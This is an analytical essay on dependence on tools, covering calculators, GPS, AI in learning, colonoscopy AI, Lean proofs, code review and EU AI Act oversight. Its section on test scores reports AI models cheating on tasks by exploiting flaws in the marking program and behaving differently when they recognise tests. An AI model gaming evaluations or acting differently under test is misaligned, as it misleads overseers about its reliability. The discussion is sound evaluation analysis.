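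Later summaries sometimes don't distinguish between tests that allowed calculators and tests that didn't. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite Hembree and Dessart together with Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies as evidence that calculators improved students' skills instead of weakening them. That is accurate for Hembree and Dessart, but Boyle and Farreras (2015) point out in *The Effect of Calculator Use on College Students' Mathematical Performance* that the improvement Ellington found was on tests that allowed calculators. On tests without them, Ellington's results were mixed, although she found no harm. An earlier review of 34 studies, *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, also found the clearest gains in computation when students could use calculators in the test.

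An experiment by Boyle and Farreras shows that how much a calculator helps depends on the questions in the test. They gave 200 American college students ten questions from a primary-school arithmetic test and randomly assigned 103 of them a basic calculator. Of the students with calculators, 56% got everything right, compared with 33% of those without. On the three plainest calculations, the students with calculators made 5 errors in total and the others made 54. On two of the word problems, however, each group made 25 errors.

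This experiment varied only what the students had on the desk that day, so it can't show whether years of using calculators had made them worse at arithmetic. It does show that people using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, and therefore go on practising that.

### Navigation and spatial memory

A driver cannot notice that a route is wrong without a rough idea of where he is and where his destination is. He might lack that knowledge because he never learned the area, or because he has lost some of his general ability to find his way.

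There is good experimental evidence that navigation systems make people learn less about a particular area. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which people who followed a GPS device drew worse sketch maps and pointed less accurately to landmarks than people who used paper maps or verbal instructions. In a driving simulator, spoken directions made people worse at recognising scenes they had passed and slower when they tried to repeat the route. A driver who has learned little about an area will find it hard to tell a sensible detour from a mistake, however good his sense of direction is.

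The evidence that navigation systems damage the general ability to navigate is much weaker. The best-known source is *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020), which studied 50 young adults in Montreal who drove at least four days a week. An interviewer asked them how many hours they used GPS in a typical week, how long they had been using it and whether their use had changed over the years, then estimated each person's total hours of use.

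The participants did two tests in virtual mazes. In one, twelve paths led out from a central platform, with mountains, pyramids and other landmarks in the background. They faced two neighbouring paths at a time and had to learn which one led to a hidden object. Some people remember where that path lies in relation to the landmarks, while others memorise a response, such as going left when they see the pyramids. The researchers then showed the paths in new pairs, where a memorised response often leads the wrong way but knowledge of the layout still works. People who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way.

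GPS may weaken spatial memory, or people with poor spatial memory may use GPS more. To find out which, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 participants back about three years later. Only 13 came, partly because the follow-up was unplanned and many participants had moved away. Among those 13, people who had used GPS more since the first test showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. Believing they had a poor sense of direction did not explain why they had used it more, so Dahmani and Bohbot concluded that the GPS use caused the decline.

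Thirteen people are too few to support that conclusion. In a group this small, a correlation has to be at least about 0.55 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so any that reaches significance is likely to be an overestimate. The study also produced eleven scores from the two mazes and four measures of GPS use, so some correlations could easily arise by chance. Dahmani and Bohbot write that their resampling method corrects for this, but resampling one correlation doesn't adjust for the number of others they calculated. Even people who felt confident about their sense of direction may have had spatial memory that was already getting worse.

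In another study that Topete and colleagues review, Ishikawa found that people who had used in-car navigation more were worse at finding routes. The relationship held regardless of how people rated their sense of direction or scored on tests such as mental rotation, but the route-finding test had only three trials. Topete and colleagues found that weaker navigators reported more dependence on GPS and used it more for turn-by-turn directions. They think the influence may run both ways, with unsure navigators using GPS more and so getting less practice. Their participants also adjusted their GPS use to how well they knew a place, and most often wanted information that spatial memory cannot supply, such as traffic and arrival times.

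However, a 2025 meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin, described by Margondai and colleagues, covered 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This counts against the idea that technology weakens the mind in general. But people in the early stages of impairment may stop using devices, and the studies covered many kinds of technology, so a loss specific to navigation could easily coexist with the overall result.

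Even if Dahmani and Bohbot are right, better spatial memory would help with only some navigation errors. It might have helped the skiers bound for La Plagne notice that they were heading the wrong way, but it would not have helped the family in the outback foresee the mud.

### Students who can copy the answer

A chatbot can return a finished solution to a word problem, including the choice of what to calculate, so a student who copies it practises neither making that choice nor doing the calculation.

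Surveys are a poor way to find out how often students use AI for their work. In one earlier study of 70 undergraduates, more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) instead used activity records from ALEKS, a maths learning program that more than four million students use each year. The records covered 3.2 million attempts at problems between 2015 and 2025.

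The researchers compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot within seconds, with graph problems, which require her to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students had begun working faster for a reason other than chatbots, such as better teaching, their times should have fallen on both kinds of problem, but times on graph problems stayed stable. The table shows the change in time spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, eleven quarters after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

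| Students | Change in time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

The pattern by age makes sense if the cause is AI, because older students do more of their work alone. A separate set of 12.2 million answers, from a test that American colleges use to place new students in maths courses, also suggests that AI is the cause. Some students take the test under supervision and others take it at home. The time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 11.6% without supervision but did not change under supervision.

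All this is hard to explain without chatbots, but the evidence that students also learned less is weaker. Rismanchian and colleagues looked at questions that the placement test assigned at random, after students had had a chance to practise. Among 6,698 answers given under supervision, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students had been getting a question right, a 25% fall in the odds would reduce that to about 53%. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 2% to one of 44%, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to serious.

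In unsupervised tests, by contrast, the odds of a right answer rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could produce a fall in one setting and a rise in the other. But the two changes could have separate causes, since students who use a chatbot during an unsupervised test will get more answers right, whatever has lowered supervised scores. The data on what students remembered start only in 2020, so students in the later years may have missed some ordinary teaching during the pandemic. If that hurt their work on word problems more than on graphs, the results would show the same pattern. The similar trends in the two groups before ChatGPT count somewhat against this explanation.

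The researchers also never observed anyone using AI, and they measured study time and tested memory in different students. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes one with about 1,000 high school students. Some could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, as they liked while practising maths. Rismanchian and colleagues report that these students did 48% better in practice than students without AI. When everybody then took an exam without AI, the students who had had access to GPT-4 did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI.

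Bastani and colleagues also gave some students a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints instead of solutions. These students scored even higher in practice, 127% above students without AI, and about the same as them on the exam. The hints therefore avoided nearly all of the harm. But more than doubling the practice scores brought no clear gain on the exam, so scores achieved with AI are a very poor measure of what students have learned.

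Liu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in three randomised experiments. People given AI did better at maths and reading tasks, but did worse and gave up sooner once they had to work alone.

A study by Kosmyna and colleagues has drawn attention despite offering less evidence. In it, 54 people wrote essays with a language model, a search engine or no help. In the first session, 83% of those using the language model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Someone who can't remember what her essay says would have difficulty noticing a mistake in it. But the sample was small, and other researchers have since published criticisms of the analysis, so Margondai and colleagues treat the study as "suggestive at most".

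Neither Bastani nor Rismanchian tested whether students who practised with AI became worse at spotting its errors. They probably did, because a student who can't set up the equation for a problem about two trains will struggle to see that a chatbot has set it up wrongly. In the calculator experiments, more numerate students were more likely to become suspicious. Still, spotting an error is often easier than solving the problem, so a 17% lower exam score doesn't necessarily mean a 17% lower detection rate.

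### People who were already trained

The students in these experiments were learning something for the first time, so AI may have kept them from gaining a skill. People who learned the work before the device arrived could still lose their skill, but they may be better protected.

The most discussed evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced endoscopists at several centres before and after the AI became routine. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the change and 22.4% afterwards.

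If the patients were comparable, about six more in every 100 went home with an undetected growth. Critics doubt that they were. According to Margondai and colleagues, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The study also did not report withdrawal times (how long the doctors spent looking as they drew the instrument back out). The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though a loss of skill would be expected to lower both. A fall can be real without being statistically significant, so this objection is weaker than the first. An earlier trial had found that this kind of AI did not improve detection.

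Even if the lower detection rate were real, it could reflect a habit rather than lost skill. Doctors who are used to a machine marking growths for them may search less carefully when it is switched off. That habit would be much like the drifting attention that Parasuraman and Manzey described, and it might disappear within a few weeks of working without the AI. The study can't distinguish the two explanations. In 2026, Margondai and colleagues still described the field evidence that AI leaves people less able on their own as "currently one contested observational study", alongside research on pilots and some small or correlational findings.

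The research on pilots is better established. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who fly highly automated aircraft mostly keep their manual flying skills, but their minds wander more and they get worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. This pattern is more worrying than a general decline would be, because pilots need those mental skills to notice that the automation is wrong before they can use their manual skills to correct it.

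It may also explain why experience protects people less than one would hope. A trained person who can still do the work by hand will probably assume she could catch a machine's mistakes, but she may no longer practise looking for them.

### Teaching the checks on purpose

Defenders of calculators have long argued that schools should use the time saved to teach something more valuable. One told the Los Angeles Times that a calculator "frees [students] to think about how you go about solving the problem". In a 1981 review by Rabe, teachers reported that students with calculators were more likely to ask whether an answer was reasonable before moving on.

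Estimating is the habit that catches a wrong total, but these were teachers' impressions. Hembree's estimation results suggest that students don't reliably develop the habit on their own. If schools want students to estimate before they press equals, they will have to teach it, set exercises on it and test it. This is realistic, because a rough estimate takes a few seconds and needs no long division.

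Boyle and Farreras make the related point that students who learn differently from earlier generations have not necessarily learned less. They would like tests that separate errors of calculation from errors of understanding. Such tests would also help with checking, since a calculator prevents most calculation errors but doesn't prevent errors of understanding.

The tutor in Bastani's experiment is one way to apply the same idea to AI, because a student who gets only hints still has to do the reasoning. Rismanchian and colleagues suggest setting more problems that students cannot paste into a chatbot, though they expect there to be fewer such problems as AI systems learn to read graphs and operate browsers.

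The defence works best when checking takes a separate, easier skill than doing the work, as it usually does with a calculator. When a chatbot drafts a legal argument, a lawyer can learn to look up the citations in an afternoon. But to judge the argument she needs to be able to reason about the law, which she learned by writing arguments, and a short course in checking can't replace that practice.

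In colonoscopy, checking the AI's work is almost the same as doing the work, because a doctor can catch a growth the AI has missed only by finding it herself. A hospital could have its doctors do every tenth procedure without AI, which would keep them in practice and show whether their detection rates were falling. But if the AI finds growths that doctors miss, one patient in ten would get a worse examination for the benefit of later patients.

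## Where the comparison with advanced AI holds and where it fails

People who defend relying on AI often compare it with a calculator. In June 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told students in Tokyo that ChatGPT was like "a calculator for words", The Japan Times (2023) reported. Earlier that year the economist Erik Brynjolfsson predicted that it would be "the calculator for writing", according to Romero (2023).

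Neither Altman nor Willison was telling people to accept AI's answers unchecked when he compared it to a calculator. Altman was talking about education, and said that schools would have to change how they teach and test. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues) quotes him as calling AI "a more extreme version" of the arrival of calculators. Willison (2023), in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*, meant the comparison partly as a warning. He thought people were wrong to use ChatGPT as a search engine, because language models invent facts. He recommended giving the model the facts and asking it to summarise or rewrite them, though he had caught chatbots adding made-up details even when they were given the facts.

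The argument for trusting AI starts from the fact that people had the same fear about earlier tools. In the 1970s some teachers worried that children would be unable to count if their calculator batteries went dead, but little of what people feared came true, according to Communications of the ACM. AIhub's *It's tempting to offload your thinking to AI* (2026) points out that people also rely constantly on doctors and engineers whose work they cannot check. The argument goes further than these sources. It holds that calculator users don't check the arithmetic because the makers have already done so with tests and proofs, and that if AI companies and outside evaluators test AI systems thoroughly enough, AI users will be in the same position and checking every answer will waste their time.

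Much of the comparison holds. People can have good reason to trust a machine's outputs without understanding how it produces them, so the fact that nobody fully understands how a language model works is not a reason to distrust it. The disagreement is over whether testing can justify trust in AI as it does for calculators.

### Four tools compared

How well the comparison holds depends partly on what the AI system does. A chatbot gives its user something to read, while an agent may finish a task before anyone looks at what it has done.

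| | Calculator | Navigation system | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of task | The functions on its keys | Routes between places on its map | Almost any question in words | Any job its tools allow |
| Right answer defined in advance | Yes | Partly, since the best route depends on the driver | For some questions | Often only for parts of the job |
| Visible errors | Only if the number looks implausible | Often at the next turn, seldom further ahead | Often not, since wrong answers are fluent too | Easily buried among many steps |
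| Cost of an independent check | Seconds | Almost nothing for a turn, much more for a whole route | From a minute to an expert's fee | Up to the cost of redoing the job |
| Who tests it | The maker | Makers of receivers and software, with much less testing of road data | The developer and outside researchers, on sample questions | The developer and outside researchers, on sample tasks |
| One fault reaching many users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and many copies can act at once |
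| Size of loss | Usually small | Usually minutes, occasionally lives | From a wrong film date to a wrong diagnosis | As large as its permissions allow |

Someone testing a calculator can work out beforehand what 6,766 ÷ 12 should give, and every user who types it wants that number. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, describes a calculator's result as formally well-specified and verifiable, and argues that it is never clear whether a chatbot's results match what the user wanted. Many questions put to chatbots do have a definite answer, so "never" is too strong. But no tester can work out beforehand the right answer to "should I take this job?", so a chatbot's test scores mostly measure its performance on questions with definite answers.

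Those scores are harder to apply to a particular user when a system has many uses. Anthony Bucci, in a reply that Willison printed under his own post, objected that a calculator has a well-defined set of uses while a language model has an open-ended one. Suppose a chatbot answers 990 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and the ten it gets wrong are the only ten about tenancy law. A tenant who puts p at 1% because of the overall score would be badly mistaken, like the driver who judges a forest track by the system's record in cities. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, notes that systems trained mostly on a few dominant languages are markedly less reliable in others. Two people can therefore ask the same question in different languages and face different error rates, which doesn't happen with a calculator.

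Small errors also accumulate in long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and go uncorrected, it will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so this estimate is too pessimistic, but it shows why a record of correct single answers is weak evidence of reliability in long jobs. Harm can also occur before the user checks the work. A user who finds out the next day that an agent sent money to the wrong account may be unable to get it back.

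The fact that one fault can reach many users does not separate AI from the older tools. The Pentium flaw was in every chip of the same design, and one wrong road closure can divert everyone who uses the same map. Shared faults have an advantage too, because one user can discover the fault on everybody's behalf and the maker can then fix it for all of them. This is easier if the fault is repeatable. Anyone with a flawed Pentium could type in Tim Coe's two numbers and see the wrong answer. Andy Baio pointed out to Willison that a chatbot may give slightly different replies to the same prompt, so a user who reports an error may be unable to reproduce it, and neither may the developer. (Repeatability is no evidence of accuracy, of course. The Pentium was wrong in the same way every time.)

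### Bounded scope and plain reliability

Osano, who writes about mathematics teaching at the University of Cape Town, gives the most detailed account of why calculators turned out to be safe. Students learned the basic skills before using calculators for them, and calculators could do only part of the work. A calculator could evaluate an expression, but it could not turn a problem into an equation, prove a theorem or explain a result, so students still had to learn those things. A chatbot produces plausible work for all of these tasks, so its limits don't force students to learn any of them.

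The other feature Osano considers essential is *legible reliability*, meaning that the user can tell where the tool is reliable. A calculator gives right answers within its range and no answers outside it. Most calculators, for example, show an error message when the user tries to divide by zero. A chatbot gives no such signal when a question is beyond its ability, and a novice may find its wrong answers as convincing as its right ones.

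This comparison is a little generous to calculators. The Casio that Thimbleby examined could turn 2 + 4 into 150 without a warning, and most students in the rigged-calculator experiments accepted a wrong answer to a division problem. But users can know when a machine is likely to be reliable even if individual errors are hard to see. A calculator user can learn in advance that errors usually come from mistyped numbers, the wrong mode or a minus sign, and can watch for those. The equivalent list for a chatbot would be very long, and a new version of the model could make it out of date.

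Osano also distinguishes *bounded* checks, which confirm an answer without redoing the work, from *unbounded* checks, which take nearly as much skill as producing the answer. Multiplying back to check a division is bounded, while choosing a model of population growth needs an unbounded check. For example, a population of 100 animals might be growing at a continuous rate of 10% a year. An *exponential* model assumes that the rate never changes, while a *logistic* model assumes that growth slows as the population approaches a limit, say 10,000. After ten years the two models predict about 272 and 267 animals, a difference that a field survey could hardly detect. After 60 years they predict about 40,300 and 8,000. Substituting each solution back into its equation confirms the algebra, but choosing between the equations requires knowledge of the animals' food and territory.

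Osano concludes that a student should delegate only what she can verify independently. That is sensible advice for someone learning mathematics but far too strict as a general rule. It would stop most patients from following a doctor's advice and most people from using a computer. A person who cannot verify an output can still reasonably accept it if somebody competent has checked it or tested the process behind it. Osano's argument is strongest when nobody has done either, which is usually the case for a chatbot's answer to one person's particular question.

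### Handing over a step or the whole problem

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard is less concerned with whether a tool is reliable than with what its user still does. In an interview with Aaron James, he says technology makes people more capable when they use their higher-level abilities to coordinate how they hand over lower-level ones. He argues that people cannot also hand over the higher-level abilities, which he calls executive and which include good intellectual habits. If an AI system does the thinking, reading and arguing for an essay, the student gets an essay but not the practice. His 2026 paper on this is titled *Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will*.

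Rismanchian and colleagues use the distinction to explain why copying a chatbot's solution to a homework problem counts as cognitive surrender, whereas multiplying on a calculator does not. Voinea and colleagues make a similar point by dividing the use of a tool into inputs, transformation and outputs. When friends split a bill, a calculator does only the transformation. The friends have to decide which numbers to add, what to divide by and what the answer means. A chatbot can take part in all three stages.

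A chatbot does not have to take over a whole task, however. A programmer who asks one for a small function and then tests it has handed over only a step. A calculator can also take over too much. Guest gives the example of a child who has not yet learned addition and can use a calculator to avoid learning it, although the same calculator does an adult no harm. Pritchard's distinction is therefore between two ways of using a tool, and it counts against AI mainly because a chatbot makes it so easy to hand over everything.

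Voinea and colleagues think the analogy is a useful starting point for schools. They cite four meta-analyses in which students who used language models generally achieved more, although most of the experiments were short and had no follow-up tests. Margondai and colleagues call it an open question whether AI will break the reassuring pattern of earlier tools. They say it might, because those tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts. They describe this as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

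Pritchard's argument also doesn't settle whether an answer is accurate. A person can stay in full control of her reasoning and get the wrong answer, or copy a right one without thinking. He argues that people should keep control because they lose their judgement if they stop exercising it. This is a good reason to write some essays unaided, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to accept a particular output.

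Pritchard draws on the idea of *extended cognition*, that a tool can become part of a person's thinking. When Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in 1998, they used the example of Otto, a man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook. One of their conditions for counting the notebook as part of his thinking was that he automatically accept what he finds in it. A calculator comes much closer to Otto's notebook than a chatbot does. Margondai and colleagues point out that people should not automatically accept a chatbot's output, so they regard a chatbot as something to consult.

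### Why navigation is an awkward case

Satellite navigation already lacked most of what Osano and Pritchard ask for. Its maps include untested data for some roads, and its instructions sound equally confident on a motorway and a forest track, so drivers cannot tell how reliable it is. Drivers also hand over more than one step, since they choose only the destination and the system chooses the whole route. If people could reasonably trust only tools whose reliability they could judge, they should have given up navigation systems years ago, which would almost certainly have left them worse off.

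Drivers manage without these features because most mistakes delay them by only a few minutes, they soon see from the road that something is wrong, and they can stop or turn round. People can therefore make good use of a tool whose reliability they can't judge, as long as its errors do little harm and can be reversed. Many questions people ask chatbots carry similarly small risks. For example, a cook who follows a bad recipe from a chatbot loses a meal but can tell that it went wrong.

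The objection has limits. In the incidents that Lin and colleagues collected, the most common technical cause was road information whose reliability drivers had no way to judge. A tool that lacks Osano's features is likely to cause trouble, even if people can manage without them when little is at stake. An agent with access to a company's accounts or its customers' records lacks these features, and its errors may be serious and irreversible. People would need somebody else to have checked its work, or good evidence from tests, to trust it as they trust a calculator.

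### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the best example of AI output that others can check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its models, many with proofs checked in Lean.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step of a proof follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The result does not depend on how the author found the proof or how convincing it sounds. Lean can also list the axioms a proof depends on, which shows whether its author has added an assumption or left a gap.

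Osano gives judging a proof as an example of an unbounded check, and cites research in which undergraduates judged proofs poorly and relied on surface features such as the use of symbols. Once a proof is written in Lean, judging its steps becomes a bounded check that a computer can do.

But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that the statement means what the author intended. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions. In a statement about more complicated objects, the conditions can contradict each other much less obviously, and the theorem will be just as empty. A formula in Lean can also look right but mean something different from the same formula on paper, because Lean has its own conventions. With natural numbers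 (0, 1, 2 and so on), it evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, and it also gives 0 as the result of dividing by zero.

An expert has to confirm the statement, but this usually takes much less time than checking the whole proof. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes two hours to read a formal statement with its definitions and 40 hours to referee a full paper. If all 722 manuscripts had formal proofs, confirming their statements would take 1,444 hours, compared with 28,880 hours to referee every paper. OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so those still need full refereeing.

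The comparison with a calculator holds best for mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. A specialist confirms that the formal statement says what it is meant to say, and a computer checks the proof. Everyone else can then use the theorem without repeating either check, just as they use a processor whose division Intel's engineers have verified. This works because mathematics has exact rules for what counts as a proof. Writing a doctor's diagnosis or a business plan in Lean would not help, because the difficult part is establishing whether its assumptions are true.

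### More code for the same reviewers

Programmers can run an AI system's code and test it automatically, but those tests cover only what somebody thought to include. Many teams therefore also have a colleague review each change. A developer submits the change as a *pull request*, and the reviewer either sends it back or approves it for merging into the shared code. If the change causes trouble later, the team can undo it.

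A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests per developer doubled, while the share merged and the share later reverted stayed flat. This could mean that AI helps developers write twice as much code of the same quality, or that reviewers are checking each change less thoroughly. If every change needs one reviewer, each developer now has twice as many changes to review, and each change gets half as much of her time unless she spends twice as long reviewing.

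The merge rate does not show which of these explanations is correct. In the invented example below, reviewers reject a change only if they find a serious fault in it.

| | Before | After, with equally good code and review | After, with worse code and thinner review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a serious fault | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of the faults that reviewers catch | 80% | 80% | 40% |
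| Merge rate | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Merged changes that are faulty | 2.2% | 2.2% | 13% |

In the last column, the code is twice as likely to be faulty and reviewers catch half as large a share of the faults. The merge rate therefore stays at 92%, but the share of merged code that is faulty rises about sixfold.

The flat revert rate is some evidence against a decline this large, because developers would probably have found many of the extra faults and reverted the changes. It is much weaker evidence about faults that take a long time to appear, such as security holes, or that developers fix with another change instead of a revert. Because the number of changes doubled, a flat rate also means that the number of reverts doubled.

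A company could find out more by recording how long reviewers spend on each change and asking other programmers to check a random sample of the merged code. Both would take time from people who are already reviewing more than before. Calculators did not create this problem, because nobody had to review the extra sums people did with them.

### Test scores that depend on the model's behaviour

Lean and code review check particular outputs. Most users of AI have neither, so they depend on tests of the system as a whole. Those tests are useful only if the system behaves the same way during testing as it does in ordinary use.

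METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 it found that one model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Cheating means obtaining a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks it.

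The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one, a gap far larger than ordinary measurement error. METR did not consider its figures robust. Neither way of scoring is clearly right, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly, and the attempt doesn't show whether it could. The cheating may matter more than the time horizon to someone deciding whether to rely on the model, because it might also make their own task look finished when it isn't.

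A calculator cannot behave differently when it is being tested. For a given design and input, engineers see the same output in the laboratory that users get. When a test happened to trigger the Pentium flaw, the chip gave the same wrong answer it would have given in an office.

AI models can also recognise some tests and may behave differently when they do, which can make a test much less informative. In an invented example, one model in ten has a serious tendency to misbehave in use, a test exposes nine out of ten such models, and models without the tendency always pass. A pass then lowers the chance that a model has the tendency from 10% to about 1.1%. But if the models with the tendency recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test exposes only 18% of them, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 8.4%. Repeating the test will add little if a model that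 recognised it once recognises it every time.

Software that behaves differently when tested is older than language models. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Independent researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose, so investigators could look for it in the code. If a model learns in training to behave differently when tested, there may be no such code to find.

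The same remedy still applies. Developers can examine samples of a model's ordinary work, where it is less likely to behave as if it were being tested, and can build tests from real jobs so that tests are harder to distinguish from ordinary use. A good test record is still evidence, but it is weaker evidence than the same record would be for a calculator, and weaker still if the model was caught cheating to get it.

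### Human oversight in European law

If testing an AI system is not enough, the fallback is to have a person watch it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The high-risk category includes many systems for hiring, education and credit scoring, but generally not an ordinary chatbot that answers questions at home.

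Under the article, overseers must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely automatically on a system's outputs ("automation bias"). They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs correctly, override them and stop the system.

None of these rules apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

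Critics of the awareness requirement mainly argue that warning people changes little, and the experiments largely support them. The only measure that helped Skitka's students was an explanation of automation bias, which is close to what Article 14 seems to call for, but it did not reduce omission errors. Awareness may therefore help an overseer question a recommendation to reject a job applicant, but it is unlikely to help her notice a good applicant the system never showed her.

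Article 14 requires more than awareness when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Skitka's two-person crews caught no more errors than people working alone, but the crew members shared one task and could each leave the checking to the other. Separate confirmation may work better if the second person does not know what the first decided and both have evidence other than the system's output.

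Adding a person does not reliably improve on the machine, either. Margondai and colleagues discuss Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, and conclude that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. The experiments show that a company cannot assume an improvement, but they are a poor basis for predicting how any particular overseer will perform, because most used simpler systems than today's language models and their results varied enormously.

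Osano traces a further difficulty to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. When a company automates routine work, a person remains responsible for whatever the machine cannot do but gets less practice at doing it. Article 14 requires that she have the authority to override the system, but this does not give her the practice or the time to do so. If she has to approve 200 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each.

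A company can test its overseers by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many they catch. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so whether companies run such tests will depend largely on the technical standards written under the Act and on the regulators who enforce it.
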